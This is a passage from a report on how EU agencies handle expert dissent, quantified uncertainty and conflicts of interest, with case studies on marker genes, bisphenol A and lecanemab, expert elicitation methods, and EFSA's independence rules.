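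Under the new text, the Commission may also ask ECHA to prepare a classification proposal when EFSA and another EU body disagree on whether a substance meets the legal criteria for a hazard such as carcinogenicity. The proposal then goes through the usual procedure, including review by RAC. For other disagreements, Article 30 still sets no deadline and names no body to settle them. The bodies must explain their positions, and the Commission has to choose between them.

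### Two dissenters on antibiotic resistance genes

Developers of genetically modified plants have often inserted a gene that makes cells resistant to an antibiotic. When they treat the cells with the antibiotic, only those that took up the new genes survive. The resistance gene stays in the plant, which raises the question of whether bacteria in soil or the gut could acquire it.

The marker gene nptII confers resistance to the antibiotics kanamycin and neomycin. Doctors use kanamycin as a second-line treatment for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis. In 2008 the Commission asked EFSA for a consolidated opinion on antibiotic resistance marker genes, and EFSA gave the question to its panels on GMOs and biological hazards.

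The panels concluded that nptII and a second gene, aadA, were unlikely to harm health or the environment. Nobody had shown a transfer from plant to bacterium in nature or in the laboratory, largely because plant and bacterial DNA share too little sequence for the gene to integrate into the bacterial genome. Resistance genes of this type are also already widespread in bacteria. The panels acknowledged that researchers can miss rare transfers, cannot estimate exposure well, and often cannot trace where a bacterium got its gene.

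Two members of EFSA's biological hazards panel disagreed about the possibility of harm from antibiotic resistance genes. Agence Europe's *Antibiotic resistance genes unlike to harm health or environment, says EFSA* (2009) reported that this was the first time in about six years of opinions that EFSA's experts had not been unanimous.

In April 2009 EFSA asked the panels whether the minority opinions called for clarification of the joint opinion and what further scientific work, if any, was needed. The panel chairs answered that the members had considered the objections extensively while preparing the opinion and that nothing more was needed for the time being. EFSA published the exchange in June. The GMO panel meanwhile found that the joint opinion gave it no reason to change its earlier assessments of a maize and a starch potato containing nptII.

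EFSA asked the right question, but the people who answered it led the panels from which the two members had dissented. That December, EFSA revised its rules for its panels and clarified how a member issues a minority opinion. The timing suggests a link with the marker-gene case.

The dissent later mattered in court. In 2010 the Commission authorised the starch potato Amflora. It had revised its draft decisions to rely on the 2009 opinion but had not sent them back to the committees of member states. Hungary sued, and in December 2013 the General Court annulled the authorisation because of that omission. The judges observed that the 2009 opinion contained more uncertainty than earlier ones and included minority opinions, so governments might have voted differently on the revised drafts.

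### Bisphenol A: a 20,000-fold cut that two authorities rejected

Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans, and small amounts pass into food. In April 2023 EFSA cut the tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable harm, by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms.

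EFSA relied most heavily on a 2016 study of mice whose mothers had received bisphenol A during pregnancy and nursing. The offspring had a higher share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in the spleen. EFSA estimated the dose that raises this share by 40 per cent, converted it into an equivalent human dose and took the cautious lower end of the estimate, 8.2 nanograms. It then divided this by safety factors of 2.5 for the remaining difference between mice and people, 10 for differences among people, and 2 for other uncertainties.

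8.2 ÷ (2.5 × 10 × 2) = 0.164, which rounds to 0.2 nanograms.

EMA was concerned because bisphenol A can leach into medicines from packaging and equipment. It commented on EFSA's draft, and staff and experts from the two agencies met in November 2022 but failed to agree. The agencies then wrote a joint report under Article 30 (EMA, 2023), in which most of the argument is about what counts as an adverse effect.

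Toxicologists distinguish an apical endpoint, which is a disease or injury such as asthma or infertility, from an intermediate endpoint, which is a change in the body, such as an increase in Th17 cells, that may lead to one. EMA accepts an intermediate endpoint as the basis for a limit only if there is direct evidence that it lies on the causal path to the harm. It found no such evidence for the Th17 increase and pointed to a large American programme of rat studies that had detected no immune damage at low doses.

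EFSA replied that the rat programme had not measured Th17 cells in mice. It considered the evidence as a whole sufficient because Th17 cells play a part in human inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis, and later mouse studies had found the same effect at similar doses. It agreed with EMA that there was no direct causal link between Th17 cells and the common type of allergy.

The agencies also draw on different kinds of study. EMA's core evidence is the studies that companies submit for approval, which follow international test guidelines. EFSA was re-evaluating a chemical already on the market and reviewed all the available research, including academic studies that followed no guideline. The report concluded that the agencies could not converge because their purposes, methods and definitions of harm differed.

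One of EMA's arguments was weak. It questioned the new limit on bisphenol A because Europeans' urine contains far more of the chemical than it would if their intake were within the limit. The same excess would appear if the limit were correct and people were consuming too much.

BfR, the German institute that had drafted the glyphosate assessment, raised more specific objections. According to BfR, the mice that provided the key evidence lived in polycarbonate cages and ate feed that nobody had tested for bisphenol A, so their real dose was unknown. BfR also objected that, with few exceptions, EFSA had considered only studies from 2013 to 2018. It added that the factor for converting mouse doses to human doses came from measurements on one or two animals during a single hour, while two better studies gave clearly different results.

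BfR calculated a limit of 200 nanograms, 1,000 times EFSA's. It attributed a factor of 10 to 100 to the mouse-to-human conversion, which leaves another factor of 10 to 100 for the choice of endpoint and the handling of uncertainty. The table compares each limit with the intakes in BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products*, which are EFSA's 2015 estimates minus the exposure from till receipts.

| Limit (nanograms per kg per day) | Adults' intake (130–410) as a multiple of the limit | Children's and adolescents' intake (40–870) as a multiple of the limit |
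|---|---|---|
| EFSA 2015: 4,000 | 0.03–0.1 | 0.01–0.2 |
| BfR 2023: 200 | 0.7–2 | 0.2–4 |
| EFSA 2023: 0.2 | 650–2,050 | 200–4,350 |

Almost everyone exceeded EFSA's new limit by a factor of hundreds or more, while some people exceeded BfR's limit severalfold and others did not exceed it. But BfR's limit was still 20 times stricter than the old one, so both agencies had moved in the same direction.

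EFSA published its joint reports with EMA and with BfR on the same day as its opinion, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Interest groups cited whichever position supported their own. Medical Xpress' *EU watchdogs disagree about health risk of Bisphenol A* (2023) reported that the French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir used EFSA's opinion to demand a ban on all bisphenols. BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023) noted that the trade association Plastics Europe cited the authorities' criticism against EFSA.

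Despite the disagreement, the Commission banned bisphenol A in most food packaging and utensils in December 2024. New experiments could settle BfR's objection to the conversion factor, but they would help less in deciding how much evidence is needed to treat a change in cell counts as a harm. On that question, the joint report with EMA clearly set out the two positions for the Commission.

### Lecanemab: refused, then recommended by the narrowest majority

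Lecanemab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Eisai sells it with Biogen as Leqembi. In the main trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received the drug or a placebo. After 18 months, average scores on an 18-point dementia scale, where higher is worse, had risen by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with placebo.

The drug can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, known as ARIA. Most cases cause no symptoms, but some trial patients had serious ones. The risk is highest in people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene. On 25 July 2024 CHMP recommended refusal, and EMA (2024) published the committee's reasons the next day. It thought the delay in decline was too small to outweigh the danger.

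Under the law quoted in EMA's procedural guidance, a company has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days to submit detailed grounds. Eisai narrowed its application to people with at most one copy of ApoE4, which removed 274 trial participants from the analysis. The table shows the results for the remaining 1,521, taken from a statement EMA issued afterwards (EMA, 2024).

| | Lecanemab | Placebo |
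|---|---|---|
| Rise in dementia score after 18 months | 1.22 | 1.75 |
| Patients with brain swelling (ARIA-E) | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Patients with small brain bleeds (ARIA-H) | 12.9% | 6.8% |

Among all patients on lecanemab, including those with two copies of the ApoE4 gene, 12.6 per cent had swelling and 16.9 per cent had bleeds. Patients with one copy or none had a lower risk and a slightly larger benefit, 0.53 points instead of 0.45. In November 2024 CHMP recommended approval for that group, on condition of repeated brain scans, controlled access to the drug, and a registry of treated patients.

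The vote was 17 out of 32 in favour, according to EMA's *Minutes for the meeting on 11-14 November 2024* (2024). That is the minimum for a positive opinion. Sixteen people signed the dissent: the 15 voting members in the minority and the Norwegian member, who has no vote.

Their statement, in an appendix to EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024), accepts that patients badly need a treatment. The dissenters wanted especially convincing results because the company had only one main trial, and they doubted that a gap of about half a point makes a noticeable difference to patients. An advisory group of clinicians and patient representatives had also judged the effect too small to matter clinically. (EMA had annulled an earlier advisory meeting on the drug over a conflict of interest.)

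On safety, they stressed that there had been deaths linked to the side effects, even in the narrower group, and that scans and access rules could not fully prevent this. About 0.8 per cent of patients had serious ARIA. They expected worse outcomes in ordinary practice than in a trial, where doctors follow patients closely. They also thought a registry that tracked only treated patients would be hard to interpret, a weakness the General Court had also found in the monitoring of bees.

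Both halves of the committee used the same trial and largely the same numbers, but they disagreed about whether a 30 per cent slower decline, about half a point on the scale, was worth a small risk of death. Science can inform that choice, but a committee of pharmacologists has no special authority to make it.

In January 2025 the Commission asked CHMP whether new safety information required a change to its opinion on lecanemab, and whether the conditions were clear enough. In February CHMP answered that its opinion did not need updating. Eisai and Biogen announced in a press release, reprinted in Awesome Capital's *CHMP Reaffirms Positive Opinion for Biogen-Eisai Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's* (2025), that the committee had reaffirmed its positive opinion "by consensus". A member who thought in November that the drug did more harm than good could still think so and agree that the new information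 changed nothing, so the word "consensus" probably made the committee sound more united than it was.

The governments were divided too. Their standing committee gave "no opinion", as Alzheimer Europe's *The European Commission refers lecanemab decision to Appeal Committee* (2025) reported, and the case went to the appeal committee. The Commission authorised the drug in April 2025, long after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. BioCentury's *Leqembi marks fifth disagreement between FDA and CHMP on neurology medicines* (2024) counted CHMP's refusal as its fifth in several years of an FDA-approved drug for a neurodegenerative disease.

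### How often experts dissent

Nobody seems to have published a count of dissents across the three European agencies, but a split like the one on lecanemab is unusual. At the same meeting, CHMP reached consensus on several other applications, including new uses for the medicines Jakavi, Kevzara and CellCept.

*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines the internal reviews that the FDA must publish after it approves a new drug. It covers all 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015 and reports at least one disagreement in the files on 42 of them (24 per cent). In 12 files (7 per cent), reviewers or managers disagreed about whether to approve the drug. Most of the other disagreements were about conditions of approval, such as safety warnings or further studies. Of the 155 disagreements,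 137 were between different disciplines or involved management, and 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline.

These figures do not predict a European rate. FDA specialists write separate reviews before anyone reconciles them, so their early differences stay on file, while a CHMP member who is persuaded during discussion leaves no record of having disagreed. The study also excluded rejected drugs and unrecorded disagreements. It does show how much disagreement a consensus can hide, because the official outcome was approval in all 174 cases. The FDA was by then replacing the separate reviews with a single integrated one, and MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether such disagreements would still be made public.

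### One agreed opinion or published dissent

There are serious arguments for publishing only what a committee agrees on. Politicians consult experts because they cannot weigh mouse studies themselves. If an agency publishes majority and minority views with equally technical reasons, politicians have to weigh the evidence after all. Published dissent also helps anyone who wants to delay action. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how tobacco and fossil fuel interests promoted a few contrarian scientists to make well-established findings look unsettled.

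John Beatty and Alfred Moore reject this argument in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They hold that an expert group's authority comes from the quality of its deliberation, which a competent minority improves by making the majority defend its position. If outsiders expect unanimity, members come under pressure to hide their doubts, and readers learn little from the reported agreement.

Beatty and Moore propose deliberative acceptance, in which the whole group, including the dissenters, lets a position stand as the group's own because the dissenters agree that their objections received a fair hearing, and the group reports the split accurately. This test is demanding because only the dissenters can say whether the group has met it. In the marker-gene case, the assurance came from the chairs rather than the dissenters. Wal's complaint about the minutes suggests that EFSA failed the test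 in 2016, at least in how it reported the discussion.

The philosopher of science Miriam Solomon is more sceptical of group discussion itself. In *Groupthink versus the Wisdom of Crowds* (2006) she argues that members of a deliberating group often defer to confident colleagues and keep back what they know, so combining independent judgements can work better. One objection is that a tally of judgements contains no reasons, and after the titanium dioxide rulings an opinion without reasons would not withstand a legal challenge. But a committee can use both independent judgement and discussion. When CHMP has the co-rapporteur write a complete second report on a new medicine, it gets two separate written judgements before the discussion starts.

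In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann accept that some dissent is dishonest or harmful, but argue that nobody has a reliable test for it. Excluding everyone with industry funding, for example, would silence some honest critics and miss some dishonest ones. They also think that many public disputes that look scientific are really about values, so a firmer scientific consensus would not end them.

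The lecanemab case supports the argument that publishing dissent reveals differences in values, since CHMP members agreed on most of the facts. A defender of issuing a single opinion could reply that the dissenters were therefore not really speaking as scientists, but the same would be true of the majority. This strengthens the case for publishing dissent, because governments need to know which parts of an opinion they can judge as well as the experts can.

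The European rules do little to reduce the danger of exploitation. Neither RAC's rules nor the General Food Law Regulation obliges the majority to answer the dissenters' reasons. A reader who finds an objection in an appendix often cannot tell whether the committee refuted it or merely outvoted it. A short written answer to each dissent would help, and would give a court evidence that the committee had weighed the point. Wal's experience suggests that the dissenter should see that answer before the agency publishes it.

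## Stating uncertainty in numbers: probability scales and expert elicitation

Officials can learn from a published dissent that experts disagree, but seldom how sure each side is. Ordinary words for likelihood are also imprecise. In 2015 EFSA concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely" to pose a carcinogenic hazard, which one reader could take to mean one chance in a thousand and another one in five. In 2018 EFSA attached percentages to such words. On its scale "unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 33 per cent, presumably far higher than the pesticide experts had in mind.

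### From a list of doubts to a probability

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out a procedure for all of EFSA's scientific work. Assessors begin by wording the question so that some study or measurement could, at least in principle, answer it for certain. They check each word and replace vague ones such as "high" and those such as "safe" that contain a judgement about acceptable risk.

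They then list the sources of uncertainty in the evidence and in their own methods. In routine assessments they need only look for unusual ones, such as a study that departed from the test guidelines, because standard provisions like the safety factor of 100 already cover the usual ones. Finally, they judge the combined effect of the listed uncertainties and state the probability that their conclusion is true.

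Assessors may make that judgement in one step or calculate it from judgements about its parts. Suppose they think there is less than a 10 per cent probability that a food contains more than 10 milligrams of a contaminant per kilogram, and less than a 5 per cent probability that people eat more than 0.2 kilograms of the food a day. Intake of the contaminant can exceed 2 milligrams a day only if at least one of those amounts is exceeded, so the probability that it does is below 10 + 5 = 15 per cent, even if the two uncertainties are connected.

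Benford and colleagues recommend a scale of nine steps for expressing the result. The table lists them from the lowest probability to the highest.

| Probability that the conclusion is true | EFSA's term |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | Almost impossible |
| 1 to 5% | Extremely unlikely |
| 5 to 10% | Very unlikely |
| 10 to 33% | Unlikely |
| 33 to 66% | About as likely as not |
| 66 to 90% | Likely |
| 90 to 95% | Very likely |
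| 95 to 99% | Extremely likely |
| 99 to 100% | Almost certain |

Assessors may also use "more likely than not" for anything above 50 per cent. EFSA adapted the scale from the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which EFSA had already tried in an opinion on bisphenol A. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a companion opinion, one of the main changes was to stop the ranges overlapping. On the climate panel's scale, "likely" runs from 66 to 100 per cent and so includes "very likely".

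Assessors should choose the percentages first and always print them beside the corresponding word. If they cannot rule out any part of the scale, they must report that the question is inconclusive. They must describe separately any uncertainty they could not include in the probability, without calling it "minor" or "negligible". Benford and colleagues reason that anyone who can call an uncertainty negligible knows enough to include it.

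Panels apply the scale in different ways. For *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a 2023 opinion on chickens raised for meat, each expert first chose a range for every conclusion. The experts then explained their choices to one another and agreed on a single range. The published range therefore does not show whether the experts initially disagreed, just as a consensus opinion from RAC or CHMP may not.

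### Framing, training and private judgements

When data are scarce, probabilities have to come from experts, and people are often overconfident about what they know. Expert elicitation is a structured way of obtaining experts' judgements. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) divides the work among three groups: one defines the problem, one chooses the question, experts and method, and one runs the session.

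The guidance uses an invented case of contaminated food entering the EU to show how to frame a question for experts. The experts estimate the contamination on arrival after one randomly chosen journey that began with 100 bacteria per gram, because asking how fast the bacteria grow in transit would leave too much unspecified.

EFSA recommends one or two hours of training, including a practice question and some imaginary bets. Suppose an expert gives a 5 per cent probability that a quantity is below 1.1. The trainer offers a choice between a bet that pays if the quantity is below 1.1 and one that pays if someone draws the only red ball from a bag of 20. An expert who prefers either bet does not really believe the probability is 5 per cent and should revise the figure.

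In the Sheffield method, the experts first agree on the lowest and highest plausible values. Each then privately writes down a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and two quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. The elicitor, who runs the session, fits a probability curve to these figures and shows it to the experts so they can correct it. The final report names the experts and gives their reasons without revealing who gave which figures.

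### Sheffield, Delphi and Cooke

EFSA's guidance describes three methods for turning several judgements into one. In the Sheffield method, six to eight experts discuss their private figures face to face. They then agree on what an impartial observer who had heard the discussion might reasonably believe, even if none of them believes it. In the invented case, four experts gave medians of 100, 200, 350 and 500 bacteria per gram. After the discussion they settled on 275, then raised it to 330 because the fitted curve seemed to make heavy contamination too unlikely. If they had failed to agree, the elicitor would have recorded a separate curve for each group.

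The Delphi method replaces the meeting with two or three rounds of questionnaires. Between rounds, the experts see one another's answers and reasons without names, which protects them from pressure by senior colleagues. The elicitor averages the answers from the last round with equal weights. Estimates tend to become more accurate with each round because people who know less change their answers more. However, many of the studies behind this finding tested students. A single round can take five to ten weeks.

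Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by their performance on test questions from their own field, whose answers the analysts know but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low figure, a median and a high figure, and judges that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the low figure and a 5 per cent chance of being above the high one.

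With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low figure, nine between the low figure and the median, nine between the median and the high figure, and one above the high figure. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, and one with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006. The method multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges. If both experts gave equally narrow ranges, the first would get about a hundred times the weight of the second.

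### Sodium: a real elicitation

EFSA's nutrition panel used elicitation in 2019 to advise how much sodium adults should consume. *Dietary reference values for sodium* (Turck, Castenmiller et al., 2019) drew on good evidence about blood pressure, including 32 randomised trials in which eating less sodium lowered it. The evidence on disease was thin. Only a few long-term studies met the panel's criteria, and some of these linked higher sodium intake to fewer strokes. The panel also could not establish a requirement from studies that measured how much sodium people take in and lose.

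The working group on minerals therefore held a formal elicitation among its own members to weigh this evidence and express their uncertainty as a probability distribution. They judged what sodium intake goes with a reduced risk of cardiovascular disease and what intake keeps the body's sodium in balance. The panel concluded that 2.0 grams of sodium a day, the amount in about 5 grams of salt, is safe and adequate for adults.

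The elicitation let the panel answer a question that its data could not settle, but the summary of the opinion does not give the uncertainty in numbers. It reports "sufficient confidence" in a reduced risk and states that 2.0 grams is "likely" to keep most adults in balance, without the percentages that should accompany the word. The experts had also reviewed the studies themselves, which saves time, but an outsider might have questioned an assumption they shared.

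EFSA has used elicitation for other subjects with little data, as in *Health and welfare of rabbits farmed in different production systems*. Assessments of plant pests often rely on expert judgement because they need figures such as future trade volumes, according to *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment*. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) describes courses that EFSA commissioned for its staff and experts and for experts from the member states. The courses cover the three methods and a quicker, semi-formal one.

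### Five experts who disagree

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that a foreign insect will establish itself in southern Europe within five years. They answer 2, 5, 10, 40 and 70 per cent. The table combines these answers in several ways, with weights invented for illustration.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2 + 5 + 10 + 40 + 70) ÷ 5 | 25.4% |
| Median | The middle answer | 10% |
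| Weighted, if the 40% expert did best on the test questions | 0.1×2 + 0.1×5 + 0.2×10 + 0.5×40 + 0.1×70 | 29.7% |
| Weighted, if the 5% expert did best | 0.1×2 + 0.5×5 + 0.2×10 + 0.1×40 + 0.1×70 | 15.7% |

Five experts who answered 23, 24, 25, 27 and 28 per cent would also have a mean of 25.4. The mean therefore does not show whether experts nearly agree or are deeply split, as on this panel, where no one gave a figure between 10 and 40. It also depends mostly on the two highest answers, which supply 110 of the 127 points. The median would still be 10 if both of those answers had been 99. The weighted results mostly reflect which expert did well on the test questions, although they look more scientific.

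The choice of method can change the policy. A government that acts only if the probability is above 20 per cent would act on the mean and the first weighted result, but not on the other two.

When experts strongly disagree, EFSA recommends reporting the separate distributions of the opposing groups along with a combined one. Here, one group would be the three experts between 2 and 10 per cent, with a mean of about 6 per cent, and the other would be the two at 40 and 70 per cent, with a mean of 55 per cent. The combined mean for all five would be 25 per cent.

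Assessors can also look for the fact that the experts disagree about. Suppose all five agree that the insect has an 80 per cent chance of establishing itself if it survives frost and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. The expert who answered 2 per cent must then think there is about a 1 per cent chance that it survives frost, and the one who answered 70 must think there is about an 87 per cent chance. Testing the insect in a cold chamber would do more to settle the disagreement than averaging the experts' answers.

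### Do performance weights improve accuracy?

Early results strongly favoured Cooke's method, which scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens compiled. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the method's own score and the same test questions that had set the weights.

A fairer check of performance weights sets them using some questions and tests them on others. Clemen did this for 14 studies in 2008 and found no advantage over equal weights. In 2009, Lin and Cheng extended the check to most of the available studies and found a slight advantage. Cooke objected that Clemen's procedure might penalise performance weights, and reported that they did better than equal weights in 20 of 26 comparisons under a different procedure.

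A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Eight simulated experts answered 20 test questions and then 40 new ones. Simply weighting the experts by their performance on the test questions reduced the average penalty for inaccurate estimates by 13 to 19 per cent compared with weighting them equally. The common variant that tunes the weights to do best on the test questions gained little or nothing, and put nearly all the weight on one or two experts.

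The small number of test questions is a further weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Overall, the evidence supports using test questions to reduce the influence of badly overconfident experts, but gives much less support to letting one expert who appears to be the best decide the result.

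### Objections and replies

Many scientists think that putting a number on a judgement makes a guess look like a measurement. Benford and colleagues reply that experts who find a single figure too precise should give a range. This is a convincing answer for assessors, since "unlikely" without a number is just as much a guess. In its report on a brain disease of sheep and goats, *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, EFSA warned that the ranges were "not the result of precise calculations". A newspaper can still quote a single figure, such as 25 per cent, without the range.

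Errors that experts share are a harder problem, because averaging does not cancel them. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five experts reduces the variance of the error by 40 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for independent errors. Adding more experts could never reduce it by more than half. RAC's consensus on the density of titanium dioxide shows that experts can agree on a conclusion that rests on one unexamined step.

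EFSA tries to reduce this danger by recruiting people from different backgrounds. In the Sheffield method, if the group's curve is narrower than the experts' pooled private curves, the elicitor also checks that the difference reflects real learning. Neither step can reveal something that nobody in the room knows, and Benford and colleagues accept that no uncertainty analysis can include unknown unknowns.

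For an event with no track record, analysts can't write test questions that closely resemble it, and skill on other questions may not carry over. Forecasts of catastrophic harm from AI have this problem. EFSA nevertheless holds that experts can give a probability for any well-defined question if they have at least some relevant evidence, and should report "inconclusive" if they have none. They can also divide the event into steps, some of which may have a track record, but this helps only if the list of steps is complete.

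Decision-makers often want a yes or no, and some laws require one. Benford and colleagues propose that decision-makers and assessors agree in advance on a level of "practical certainty", a probability close enough to 0 or 100 per cent to count as an answer. If the probability fell short of that level, the assessors would report that they cannot conclude. This rightly leaves the value choice to decision-makers, as when the agriculture ministers set the tolerable loss of honeybees. But "cannot conclude" could describe both a 60 per cent and a 90 per cent probability of harm, and a government might want to treat those very differently.

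Officials may be more willing to work with probabilities than this objection implies. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* reports that risk managers from the Commission and the member states attended a two-day workshop on degrees of certainty in November 2021 and stressed that accessible information about uncertainty is useful.

### ECHA and EMA

Neither ECHA nor EMA seems to have a common scale that ties words to probabilities, or to use formal elicitation routinely. ECHA's guidance for companies includes a chapter on uncertainty analysis, with probabilistic methods as an option. But the carcinogen categories that RAC uses do not correspond to stated probabilities that a substance causes cancer.

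CHMP's assessment reports describe the uncertainties about a medicine's benefits and harms, and include a table of the main effects with the strength of the evidence for each. The confidence intervals in these reports measure how much chance could have affected a trial's results. They do not give the probability that the benefits outweigh the harms, which is the question CHMP votes on. The close vote on lecanemab recorded how many members thought the benefits outweighed the harms, but not how sure each member was.

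## Conflicts of interest: the rules, the numbers and the court rulings

A panel's vote or probability estimate is less trustworthy if some of its members stand to gain from the answer, even if they don't notice the influence. EFSA, ECHA and EMA therefore require experts to declare their interests, and they exclude some experts from the work. EFSA defines a conflict of interest as any interest that may compromise an expert's capacity to act independently, or that people could reasonably perceive as doing so. The perception part of this definition matters most in practice, because an agency can find out who paid an expert but can rarely tell whether the money affected the expert's judgement.

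### EFSA's first decade

EFSA had a code on declarations of interests from 2004 and a fuller policy from 2007, but neither prevented a series of embarrassing cases. In 2008 the head of its unit for genetically modified organisms left to work for Syngenta, a company that sells them. Testbiotech, a German campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. In December 2011 the Ombudsman found that EFSA had not examined the move thoroughly enough.

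The chair of EFSA's Management Board, Diana Bánáti, was also on the board of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, which food and chemical companies fund. She resigned from the branch's board in 2010 after a member of the European Parliament objected, then left EFSA in May 2012 to become the branch's executive director. Campaigners found that some EFSA panel members also had ties to the institute.

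In the same month, the Parliament postponed EFSA's discharge, the yearly vote that clears an agency's accounts, and did not grant it until October. That autumn, the European Court of Auditors concluded that none of the four agencies it reported on, including EFSA, ECHA and EMA, managed conflicts of interest adequately.

By then EFSA had already tightened its rules. FoodNavigator's *EFSA to implement updated rules on conflicts of interest* (2012) reported that the rules now explicitly covered outside contractors. Scientists who had worked for industry would have to wait two years before joining a scientific group, according to The Grocer, a British trade magazine.

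Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, went through the declarations of interest that EFSA publishes. In 2013 it counted about 58 per cent of the 209 panel members as having conflicts of interest, and in 2017 it counted 46 per cent. It included direct and indirect financial ties to any company whose business fell within EFSA's remit, so a specialist in animal disease who had given paid advice on sweeteners would be counted as having a conflict.

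EFSA, working from the same forms, rejects that way of counting. It argues that an interest is not necessarily a conflict, because scientists become experts through their experience and activities, and that a tie matters only if it overlaps with the work of the expert's own group. The Observatory's percentages are a good measure of how closely food science and the food industry are connected, but not of how many opinions the industry could have swayed. EFSA's narrower count, however, can miss cases where a company pays a scientist for advice on sweeteners and has an application for a different product before that scientist's panel.

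### What EFSA's experts must declare and give up

EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) sets out the current rules, which have applied since 28 March 2025. Experts file a declaration at least once a year and update it within 45 days of any change. The declaration covers the past five years and includes jobs, shares, consultancies, management and advisory posts, research funding, patents and memberships. Experts must also declare the interests of a spouse or registered partner and of parents and children who depend on them financially.

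Two current interests bar a person from every EFSA scientific group, regardless of the group's subject or the sum involved. The first is a job with a food or feed company or a lobbying organisation, which EFSA takes to include campaigning NGOs as well as trade associations. The second is a shareholding in a company that EFSA's work affects, except through funds over which the expert has no influence. After leaving an industry job, an expert must wait two years to join a group and five to chair one. There is no waiting period after selling shares.

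For most other interests, EFSA checks only whether they overlap with the group's assigned task, or mandate. An expert who has advised a private company on a matter within the mandate, even once and without pay, cannot join until two years after the advice ended. The same applies to management posts and seats on companies' scientific boards.

Private sources may supply at most 25 per cent of an expert's research funding in the group's field, counted over the previous two years. An expert above that limit cannot join the group until two years after the funding ends. Company contributions to publicly funded projects do not count towards the limit.

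Experts may not assess their own studies or publications. If an expert's paper is one of many in the evidence, the expert leaves the meeting while the group discusses it. If the paper is the main subject, the expert cannot join the group. Teaching and research for a university or a national authority do not count as conflicts, but a national official who also helps decide what to permit on the same subject cannot join the group.

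If no one else has the necessary expertise, EFSA's executive director can grant an expert with a conflict of interest a waiver to join a working group or a pesticide peer review meeting, but never a panel. Experts with a current industry job or shares cannot get a waiver. An expert with a waiver can take part in discussion and drafting but cannot be chair or rapporteur. EFSA can also invite a person as a hearing expert, who presents information and answers questions but takes no part in the drafting, the discussion of the opinion or the vote. EFSA publishes hearing experts' declarations without screening them.

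An expert who conceals a disqualifying interest risks a reprimand, a suspension of six to twelve months, or dismissal with a ban of up to ten years. After a suspension or dismissal, EFSA must review the opinions the expert contributed to.

The rules are looser for the pesticide peer review, the procedure that assessed glyphosate. A national expert who left a pesticide company last year can take part if they now work for a public institution, unless the dossier comes from that company. Only people who attend the meetings have to file declarations of interest, so the scientists who write the rapporteur state's first draft are exempt unless they also attend.

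### The changes of 2024 and 2025

Economisti Associati's *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence* (2023) recommended, among other things, extending the duty to all of those scientists. EFSA had hired the consultants to evaluate its 2017 policy. The evaluation was favourable overall, and EFSA's Management Board responded with targeted revisions, adopting a new policy in June 2024. The detailed rules followed in March 2025.

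According to *EFSA Independence Framework* (Venier, 2025), EFSA now checks some declarations by members of its national networks and its Advisory Forum, a body of national food authorities. When EFSA gives a national organisation work equivalent to a working group's, the people who do it must meet the standards that apply to working groups. The executive director now settles Management Board members' conflicts of interest on the advice of an ethics adviser, whereas the Board used to settle them itself.

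The main limits did not change. The Parliament had wanted EFSA to screen interests against its whole remit and to apply the two-year wait to any private research funding, not just amounts above 25 per cent. A French national commission on ethics in health and the environment had recommended a wait of four or five years and a limit of 15 per cent, according to Vos and colleagues.

### What a low rate can show

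Vos and colleagues compiled EFSA's figures for the first five years under the 2017 policy. The table adds the share of declarations in which EFSA found a conflict.

| Year | Declarations screened | Conflicts found | Share | Waivers granted | Hearing experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,140 | 16 | 0.4% | 16 | 308 |
| 2019 | 2,796 | 31 | 1.1% | 16 | 319 |
| 2020 | 3,042 | 31 | 1.0% | 13 | 432 |
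| 2021 | 2,183 | 9 | 0.4% | 9 | 312 |
| 2022 | 1,690 | 7 | 0.4% | 4 | 312 |
| Total | 13,851 | 94 | 0.7% | 58 | 1,683 |

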